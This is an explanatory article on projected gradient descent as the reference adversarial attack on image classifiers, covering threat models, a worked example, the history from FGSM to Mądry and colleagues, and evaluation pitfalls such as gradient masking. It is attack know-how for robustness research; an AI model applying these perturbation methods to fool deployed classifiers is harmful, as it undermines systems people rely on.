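# Projected gradient descent as the standard adversarial attack, and how to compare attacks that use different solvers fairly

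## What does projected gradient descent compute?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding the lowest or highest value of a function over a restricted set of points. It follows the slope of the function, and whenever a step leads out of the set, it moves back to the nearest point inside. In machine learning, the name now usually refers to an attack that searches for a small change to an input that makes a trained model err. Researchers run the attack mainly to measure how robust a model is. PGD took on that role after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to attack image classifiers and to train more robust ones.

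### Adversarial examples and the allowed set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after noise too faint to see is added to it. Random noise rarely has this effect, so an attacker has to search for a change that does.

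The search needs limits, because an attacker who may repaint the whole picture can turn the pig into an airliner, and then "airliner" is the correct answer. A threat model sets these limits by stating which changes to an input the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist that every defence come with a threat model, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. Their threat model also includes the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label (untargeted) or one particular wrong label (targeted). PGD is usually untargeted, and it assumes full knowledge of the model because it needs the model's gradients. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows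 less.

For any single input, the threat model picks out an allowed set, meaning all the versions of that input that the attacker may submit. Most research defines this set with a distance and a budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest permitted size of the change. Write the change as d, a list of numbers with one entry for each coordinate of the input. For a colour image there are three coordinates per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Three distances are common:

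- The l-infinity distance is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.
- The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of d, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

The change (−0.2, 0.2) has size 0.2 in l-infinity, about 0.28 in l2 and 0.4 in l1. In two dimensions, the points within a given budget form a square in l-infinity, a disc in l2 and a diamond in l1. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an l1 budget of a suitable size lets them change a few pixels a lot.

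Some budgets have become conventional. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, it uses an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The l-infinity and l2 budgets can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so changing each by 8/255 gives a change with an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Croce and colleagues justify the budgets by saying that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, reply that this reason would support other values equally well, and they suspect that the choices are purely empirical.

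### The inner maximisation and the PGD step

The attacker wants a wrong label, but labels change in jumps and give a search nothing to follow. So the attack works on the loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y. With f for the model and x for the original input, the problem reads:

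maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε and every coordinate of x + d between 0 and 1

This problem is called the inner maximisation, and an algorithm that attempts it is called an inner solver. For a neural network, the problem has no closed-form solution, and the loss has many local maxima within the allowed set. PGD moves towards one of them as follows.

1. It picks a starting point, either the original input or a random point of the allowed set.
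2. It runs the model forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each coordinate of the input. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. It takes a step of size α in a direction that raises the loss.
4. If the new point lies outside the allowed set, it replaces that point by the nearest one inside. This replacement is the projection.
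5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

For the l-infinity distance, one round is the update

new point = P( old point + α · sign(g) )

where P stands for the projection and sign(g) replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. The attack climbs, so "descent" is a slightly odd name for it. It comes from the habit of minimising functions, and raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

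The l∞ update uses the sign of the gradient because that gives the best step if the loss is treated as linear near the current point. Among all steps that change no coordinate by more than α, the one that increases this linear loss most changes every coordinate by the full α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Under l2, the best step of length α points along the gradient, so the update uses α · g/‖g‖₂ instead. Croce and Hein (2020) state in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that, in general, the direction of steepest change depends on the norm that the threat model uses.

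The projection is easy for these two distances. Under l-infinity, PGD clips each coordinate of d to the range from −ε to ε. Under l2, it leaves d alone if its length is at most ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖d‖₂. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, so implementations clip them to that range. Liang and colleagues prove that for l-infinity, applying both operations, in either order, gives exactly the nearest allowed point. For l2, the result is always an allowed point but in general not the nearest. For example, take the input (0.9, 0.5), an l2 budget of 0.2, and a step that produces the change (0.3, 0.3). Shrinking gives (0.141, 0.141), and clipping the first coordinate of the input at 1 then gives (0.1, 0.141), a change of length 0.173. The nearest allowed change is (0.1, 0.173), which uses the whole budget. The difference here is slight, but it shows that a projection routine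 can weaken an attack even under a familiar distance. For some other distances, finding the nearest point is itself an optimisation problem.

A single run may end at a poor local maximum of the loss, so evaluators often repeat the attack from new random points. Carlini and colleagues report that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. The tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*, from the software library SecML-Torch, gives a small example with three runs of 20 steps each, a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. Eight steps can cross the allowed set from one side to the other, so each run has some steps left to change direction. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the three runs require 60 of each per image.

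The evaluator then keeps the strongest result for each input separately. Suppose that, out of ten inputs, the first run breaks inputs 1 to 4 and the second breaks inputs 3 to 6. Each run alone leaves 60% of the inputs unbroken, so averaging the runs also gives 60%. But an attacker who can make both runs breaks six inputs, so the correct figure is 40%. The evaluator also needs to keep the best point found within each run. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations and variants, that existing implementations typically return the last point they reach, even though an earlier one may have been better.

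### A linear example

The attack can be worked out by hand on a model with two inputs, a and b. The model chooses the correct label whenever the margin 3a − b − 0.5 is above zero, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), the two-class version of cross-entropy. The original input is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.5. The attacker has an l-infinity budget of 0.2, so both coordinates must stay between 0.3 and 0.7. For simplicity, the attack starts at the original input. It uses a step size of 0.08.

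Lowering a or raising b reduces the margin and raises the loss, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1) at every point.

| Step | After the gradient step | After projection | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0.34, 0.66) | (0.34, 0.66) | −0.14 | 0.77 |
| 3 | (0.26, 0.74) | (0.30, 0.70) | −0.30 | 0.85 |

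The model's output is wrong from the second step on. The third step leaves the allowed square, and the projection moves the point back to the corner (0.3, 0.7). Any further step would also leave the square, and the projection would return the point to the same corner.

For a linear model, we can check this end point exactly. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the attacker can lower the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights here are 3 and −1, so the lowest possible margin is 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.30, which PGD reached. The formula also suggests why faint noise can fool a large model. Mądry and colleagues explain in the lecture notes that a model with thousands of inputs can have a very large sum of absolute weights, so tiny changes to each coordinate can add up to a large change in the output.

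With an l2 budget of 0.2, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.2 times the Euclidean length of the weights, √10. The worst margin is then about −0.13, near the point (0.31, 0.56). With an l1 budget of 0.2, the attacker does best by changing only a, the coordinate with the larger weight, and the worst margin is −0.10. All three values are exact, so they differ only because the allowed sets differ. The disc and the diamond lie inside the square. With a neural network, nobody has these exact values, so a difference between two measured results could just as well come from the solvers.

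### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it classifies every point in the allowed set correctly. An attack checks only a few of those points. Any error it finds proves that the input is not robust, but it can miss errors at points it did not check. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

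In the linear example, an attack that stopped after one step would leave a margin of 0.18, and we would wrongly count the input as robust. The optimisation gap is the total effect of such errors on a test set, which is the robust accuracy measured with an attack minus the accuracy under the true worst case. The gap depends on whether the model misclassifies each input, not on the loss the attack reaches. An attack that stopped after two steps would reach a loss of 0.77, below the maximum of 0.85, but the model would already misclassify the input, so this input would add nothing to the gap.

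All this holds only if the attack's final points lie in the allowed set. If the budget in the example is lowered to 0.1, the worst possible margin becomes 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.1, so the input is robust. Faulty code that skipped the projection would still reach a margin of −0.14 after two steps and count a point outside the allowed set as a success. The reported robust accuracy could then fall below the true one.

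More steps and restarts usually tighten the bound. Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of one network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as 93.2% under a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Both figures are correct upper bounds, but the lower one is more informative. The number of steps needed varies a great deal between models. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a median of three steps was enough to fool an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of 4/255, whereas some images need thousands of steps, and nobody knows in advance which images the attack will succeed on.

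The true value is generally infeasible to compute. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can alter the label of certain inputs. The optimisation gap can be no larger than the distance between this bound and the attack's upper bound. But certified bounds often lie far below the true value, especially for models not trained for certification, so this limit on the gap may be loose. In most evaluations only the upper bound is available. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high figure may then reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

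### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

PGD holds the budget fixed and looks for the highest loss. Minimum-norm attacks turn the problem round:

minimise ‖d‖ over all d such that the model misclassifies x + d and every coordinate of x + d lies between 0 and 1

In the linear example, the model stops giving the correct label once the margin reaches zero. The smallest change that does this has size 0.5/4 = 0.125 in l-infinity, 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.158 in l2 and 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 in l1. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.2 succeeds because the budget exceeds 0.125.

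A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each input, so a single run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget, namely the share of inputs whose distance exceeds that budget. Scionis and colleagues call the plot of these values the robustness-perturbation curve. The simplest way to draw it with a fixed-budget attack is to rerun the attack for each value of ε, although Carlini and colleagues note that a binary search over the budget for each input saves some work. Like PGD, minimum-norm attacks can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. The distance they find is never smaller than the true minimum, so their curve lies on or above the true one.

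Liang and colleagues prefer the smallest distance as a measure of robustness because it adapts to each input and does not depend on a chosen ε. However, the constraint is harder to satisfy. PGD only has to stay within a simple shape around the input, whereas a minimum-norm attack must end up on the far side of the model's decision boundary, which has no explicit formula. Some solvers add a penalty for correct classification, but this does not guarantee that they cross the boundary. Others repeatedly replace the boundary with a flat approximation.

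### Adversarial training

The inner maximisation got its name from a method of defence. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on the training inputs. Adversarial training first attacks each input and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered version:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average of [ the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over allowed d ]

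Adversarial training draws a batch of inputs, runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, and updates the parameters on the results. The attack must run again for each batch because the model has changed. The inner solver therefore affects the trained model as well as its evaluation. Liang and colleagues warn that if the attack falls well short of the true maximum, the update can push the parameters in a misleading direction, and they note that people commonly stop the inner solver early during training.

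## Why did PGD with random restarts become the reference attack?

When Mądry and colleagues adopted PGD in 2017, it was already the standard method for large constrained optimisation problems, and most parts of their attack had appeared in earlier work on adversarial examples. They added an argument that PGD could stand in for a whole class of attacks, and they trained networks that seemed to support it.

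### From one step to many

The first attacks on neural networks used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

new point = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is one round of l-infinity PGD from the original input with a step as long as the whole budget. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that networks behave almost linearly around an input, so many tiny changes add up as they do in a linear model. For a linear model, the step is exact. In the two-input example above, FGSM would reach the corner (0.3, 0.7) in one step, while PGD took three. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error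 rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can produce a weak adversarial example. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many short steps instead. Each step changed a pixel by one level on the scale from 0 to 255, and after each step they clipped the image back into the budget. For a budget of 8 they used ten steps. This "basic iterative method" is l-infinity PGD except that it always starts from the original image. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets but did little more damage until the budget passed 32. The iterative method was stronger than FGSM at every budget below 48.

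The difference mattered even more for defences. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3 on one-step adversarial examples and then attacked it at a budget of 16. It classified 73.9% of one-step examples correctly, against 29.5% for an ordinary network. When they iterated the same attack, accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%. The network had learned to resist one algorithm, but most of the perturbations within the budget were as dangerous as before.

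Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained on FGSM examples could score higher on FGSM examples than on unaltered images. FGSM uses the true label to choose its direction, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking and advised against using FGSM to evaluate robustness. They also tried training on iterated examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suspected that getting a benefit would require much larger models.

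### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In the same year a much stronger attack came from the search for smallest changes. Its first target was defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks. For the l2 distance, their attack solves

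minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · h(x + d)

where h measures how far the target class trails the leading class in the network's raw scores, and is zero once the target class leads. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label, and a binary search finds a suitable value. Carlini and Wagner also started the search from several random points near the image. Random starts therefore predate the 2017 work as well.

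Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of h and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst. Its gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The choice of optimiser affected only speed, as plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all found equally good solutions. Carlini and Wagner offered their attack as a "better baseline" that any new defence should face.

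Carlini and Wagner's attack required a lot of computation. In their comparison of objectives, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target class. Even if a defence survived the attack, a better one might still break it. Defensive distillation had looked strong until someone wrote a better optimiser, and the evaluations of 2016 did not rule out the same thing happening to other defences.

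### Robustness as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from the guarantee they wanted and derived the attack from it. They expressed the guarantee through the min-max problem of adversarial training, which minimises the average worst-case loss. If that loss is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the model, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Finding the worst-case loss is the inner maximisation, which earlier attacks attempt in different ways. FGSM takes one step based on a linear approximation of the loss, while the basic iterative method takes several.

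The formulation also gives a reason to want a strong inner solver during training. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable, its gradient at the worst-case input shows how to change the parameters to lower the worst-case loss. Intuitively, when the parameters move very slightly, the worst-case loss changes at the same rate as the loss at the current worst point. The theorem does not strictly apply to training neural networks with PGD, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and pointed to their training curves, on which the loss under attack fell steadily.

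All this depends on solving the inner maximisation reasonably well, which earlier researchers had considered hopeless for a function with so many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues proposed that PGD from a random start was good enough. They called it a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attack uses only the gradient of the loss to decide how to change the input. They conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher maxima than PGD, so a network that resists PGD would resist all of them. They compared this with cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time can break it. Limiting attackers to gradients seemed similarly realistic to them, since nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients.

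### The evidence from 100,000 starting points

To test the idea, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the l-infinity allowed set and ran each one until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD.

For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss surface therefore seems to have many separate peaks of nearly equal height. These peaks were much lower on the networks trained against PGD.

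This is good evidence that one more run of PGD would not have changed the result for these ten images, but it is weaker evidence about the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would struggle to find them. If PGD could reach a higher maximum only from starting points in 0.003% of the allowed set, 100,000 random starts would all miss that region with a probability of about 5%. They would be more likely to miss a smaller region.

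The experiment also compared PGD only with itself. Every run used the same loss and the same kind of step, and an attack that differs in either might reach other peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested one such variant, PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss. It found fewer errors than PGD on cross-entropy, leaving 94.0% accuracy on MNIST after 40 steps, compared with 93.2% for cross-entropy. This reverses Carlini and Wagner's ranking of the two losses, but the results are compatible because the main weakness they found in cross-entropy does not arise in PGD. PGD has no distance term to balance, and its sign step ignores the size of the gradient.

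Theory has since supported a small part of the conjecture. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that PGD comes close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, with high probability. Their proof covers a two-layer network with random, untrained weights and a small l2 budget. The network's width must also grow at least as fast as the number of inputs to the power 2.5, which would mean about 17 million hidden units for an MNIST image, ignoring the unknown constant. The theorem does not establish how high the local maximum is compared with the global one.

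### What steps and restarts bought

The accuracy of the MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 shows what extra computation achieved in practice.

| Attack | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered the accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with one run. Restarts can help even if all the peaks are about equally high, because a slightly higher peak can be enough to change the label of an image close to the decision boundary. Some of the 40-step runs may also have stopped before the loss levelled off, whereas the runs in the landscape experiment all continued until it did. The returns diminish quickly. Going from 40 to 100 gradients lowered the accuracy by 1.4 points, and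 going from 100 to 2,000 lowered it by another 2.5.

Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training the same wide network on CIFAR-10. The budget was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and training against PGD used seven steps per image.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
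| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

An evaluator who had only FGSM would pick the second network as by far the most robust, although it has no robustness. Its score of 95.1% under attack, higher than on unaltered images, is another case of label leaking. The third network loses another 4.2 points when PGD runs for 20 steps instead of the seven used in training, but its accuracy does not collapse. Mądry and colleagues reported that other PGD settings made no significant further difference.

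Madry and colleagues succeeded in training against a multi-step attack where Kurakin and colleagues had failed, and they attributed much of this to the size of their network. When they trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label. They also used far smaller datasets than ImageNet, which Kurakin and colleagues had used, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

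### Open challenges

A defence is less convincing when its inventors also choose the attack, so the group asked other researchers to break its networks. For the *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they published the training code and the architecture but kept the weights of one network secret until October 2017. The best attack during that period reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. After releasing the weights, they opened a second leaderboard and entered FGSM and PGD themselves as reference points, so every later submission was ranked against PGD.

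On this network, one run of 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts lowered this to 89.62%. The best entry, from August 2021, reached 88.00%. Nearly four years of competition therefore lowered accuracy by a further 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. Some of the entries that beat PGD with restarts were also gradient attacks, including a version of PGD with better starting points, which reached 88.13%. So first-order methods could find errors that restarted PGD had missed, although there were few of them on this network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so was never covered by the conjecture, reached 88.25%.

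The *CIFAR10 challenge* leaderboard (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) was similar in late August 2018. A single 20-step run of PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 47.04%, ten restarts reduced it to 45.21%, and the best attack reduced it to 44.71%. In both challenges, restarts accounted for most of the difference in accuracy between a single run of PGD and the best known attack.

### The re-evaluation of 2018

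The strongest support came from researchers with no stake in the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat models stated in the original papers.

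Thermometer encoding is a typical case. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The output jumps from one level to the next, so an ordinary gradient attack has no gradient to follow. Its inventors tested it with an attack they had designed for the encoding and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% in combination with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which reduced the two figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had done better than the combination, probably because the combined model had trained against the inventors' weaker attack.

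To attack defences that rely on randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Accuracy fell to 0% under the averaged-gradient attack, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

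The claims made for two defences held up. One was training against PGD, for which Athalye and colleagues reported 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The other was a related method that trained on a mixture of stored and one-step examples. Its claimed accuracy was much lower, at 16% for a budget of 0.015, where PGD training kept over 70%. Athalye and colleagues recommended tests for obfuscated gradients and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of them.

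The evaluation by Athalye and colleagues helped make PGD the reference attack in two ways. Afterwards, only networks trained against PGD still had a substantial claim to robustness. Athalye and colleagues also used PGD for l-infinity budgets, running it for 100 to 10,000 steps after repairing the gradients. They thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than using an iterative one. But without the repaired gradients, PGD would have made several of the broken defences look robust.

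### PGD as a baseline

Researchers use a baseline attack as a minimum test for new defences and as the result a new attack has to beat. A model that fails against a well-known attack needs no further study. The baseline must be strong enough to make these comparisons informative, and simple enough for different groups to run in the same way. PGD takes a few lines of code and has few settings, and anyone can state how much compute it uses as a number of gradient evaluations. It is also fast enough to use in training, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack, with its binary search, was too slow.

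PGD quickly became the reference attack. In March 2018, nine months after Mądry and colleagues published their work, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) already called adversarial training with PGD "the standard baseline" and extended it to ImageNet. This training takes more compute as the number of attack steps grows, and the ImageNet experiment used 53 machines, each with one graphics processor.

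More recent work still uses PGD. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, call it a standard tool for testing robustness and use it to compare training methods on CIFAR-10. They report it alongside AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, two of which are PGD variants. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, applied untargeted PGD to the images that two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, receive along with a question. Llama was less accurate without an attack, but its accuracy fell less under attack, especially at larger budgets. Fox and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture and training may explain this. Because they used only PGD, however, the smaller drop could also mean that PGD was less effective at finding damaging perturbations for Llama.

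## When does PGD make a model look more robust than it is?

PGD can greatly overstate a model's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested a defence that trains several networks to make diverse predictions. Its inventors had attacked it with ten steps of size ε/10 and measured 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three runs per image to 7%. A different attack, developed after the defence came out, then fooled the defence on all the remaining images.

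### Step size and number of steps

With ten steps of size ε/10, a PGD run that starts from the original image can reach the edge of the allowed l-infinity set only if it never changes direction. More steps remove this limit, but a fixed step size can still make PGD overshoot a peak in the loss, because the sign update moves each coordinate by the full step size α however close the peak is. Suppose the loss along one coordinate peaks at 0.50 and α is 0.08. From 0.47, PGD moves to 0.55, then back to 0.47, and repeats this forever. If the model errs only between 0.49 and 0.51, PGD never finds the error.

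In the tests by Croce and Hein, the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, which gave no better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also varies between models. The table gives the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under PGD on cross-entropy, with five runs of 100 steps at a budget of 8/255.

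| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| "Free" adversarial training, a cheaper variant | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Feature scattering | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% |

A step of 2ε can cross the whole allowed set, so PGD with this step size works much like a random search. This step size gives the weakest attack on the first two networks but the strongest on the third, probably because the third network's gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples. An evaluator who used only the smallest step would rank feature scattering 22 points above PGD training. Stronger attacks reverse that ranking, leaving 36.6% for feature scattering and 44.0% for PGD training.

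Doldo and colleagues used the back-and-forth movement to reduce computation. With a fixed step size and no momentum, each point fully determines the next, so once PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same cycle. Their version stores a short code for each perturbation and stops when one recurs, so it gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run. They tested it on 12 robust models with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. It cut steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models and by up to 96% on CIFAR models, but by less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, where PGD rarely entered a cycle. Early stopping doesn't make PGD stronger by itself, but an evaluator can use the saved steps to try new starting points.

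Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, concludes that the loss curves of PGD attacks don't reliably indicate robustness. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD runs against small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Two of the networks had been trained against PGD, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8% and 68%. Durgule finds that the number of steps before the first error separates the networks more clearly.

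However, the loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks had accuracies of 73% and 75%, so similar curves are unsurprising. Durgule's result on gradient directions is more convincing. At the same budget, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, so steady gradients don't show how robust a model is.

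### Vanishing cross-entropy gradients

Cross-entropy can leave PGD without a direction to follow when the model is very confident. Let z_i be the model's raw score, or logit, for class i, and p_i the probability that it assigns to that class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is

gradient of cross-entropy = sum over wrong classes i of p_i · (gradient of z_i − gradient of z_y)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms, each multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. If the model is almost certain of the correct class, these probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Because l-infinity PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, a small gradient is a problem only if it is rounded to zero. Networks usually run in single precision, which rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD then leaves the input unchanged.

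The linear model from the first section shows the effect. Its margin at the input (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. Multiplying the margin by a positive constant changes no label anywhere, so it can't change the model's robustness. It does change the gradient:

| Factor | Margin | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.13 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 50 | −5.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
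| 1,000 | 500 | −2.1 × 10⁻²¹⁴, rounded to 0 | 7.1 × 10⁻²¹⁵, rounded to 0 |

With the first three factors, PGD takes the same path as before and finds an error on the second step. With a factor of 1,000, it never leaves the starting point, and we would wrongly count the input as robust. A random start might help here, because parts of the square are close enough to the decision boundary for the gradient to be nonzero. On images, random noise rarely changes the margin enough for this to work.

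Croce and Hein found the same failure in a published CIFAR-10 defence that was 81.3% accurate without an attack. Its cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero for almost every coordinate. They ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and all six versions reduced accuracy only to 78.9%. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares raw scores directly, the strongest version reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made PGD far more effective.

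### Masked and misleading gradients

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), Athalye and colleagues divided obfuscated gradients in 2018 into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. A gradient is shattered when it is missing or incorrect, for example because the model contains a non-differentiable step.

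The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately shatters gradients. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations survive, so the loss consists of many small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient describes the current plateau but not the jumps. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the input. After 100 steps with this average, accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the 50% originally reported. The network had also been trained against PGD, so adding the defence made it less robust than adversarial training alone.

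Masking can persist even at the largest possible perturbation budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on networks that classify images from paper ballots. At a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole image, so accuracy should be zero. Yet a version of PGD with momentum that used cross-entropy loss left one network with 16% accuracy.

### Randomness in the defence

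If a model makes random choices each time it runs, each PGD step follows the gradient of a slightly different model. Successive steps can then partly cancel out, and a perturbation that fools one version may not fool the next. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa measured this effect in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024). They used an ensemble that picks one of three CIFAR-10 networks at random for each prediction. The networks had different designs and were adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255. Under PGD, the networks averaged 52% accuracy when attacked individually, while the random ensemble reached 64%. Attacks that averaged the gradient over 20 draws lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 47%. Most of the apparent gain from combining the networks therefore came from noise in the gradients.

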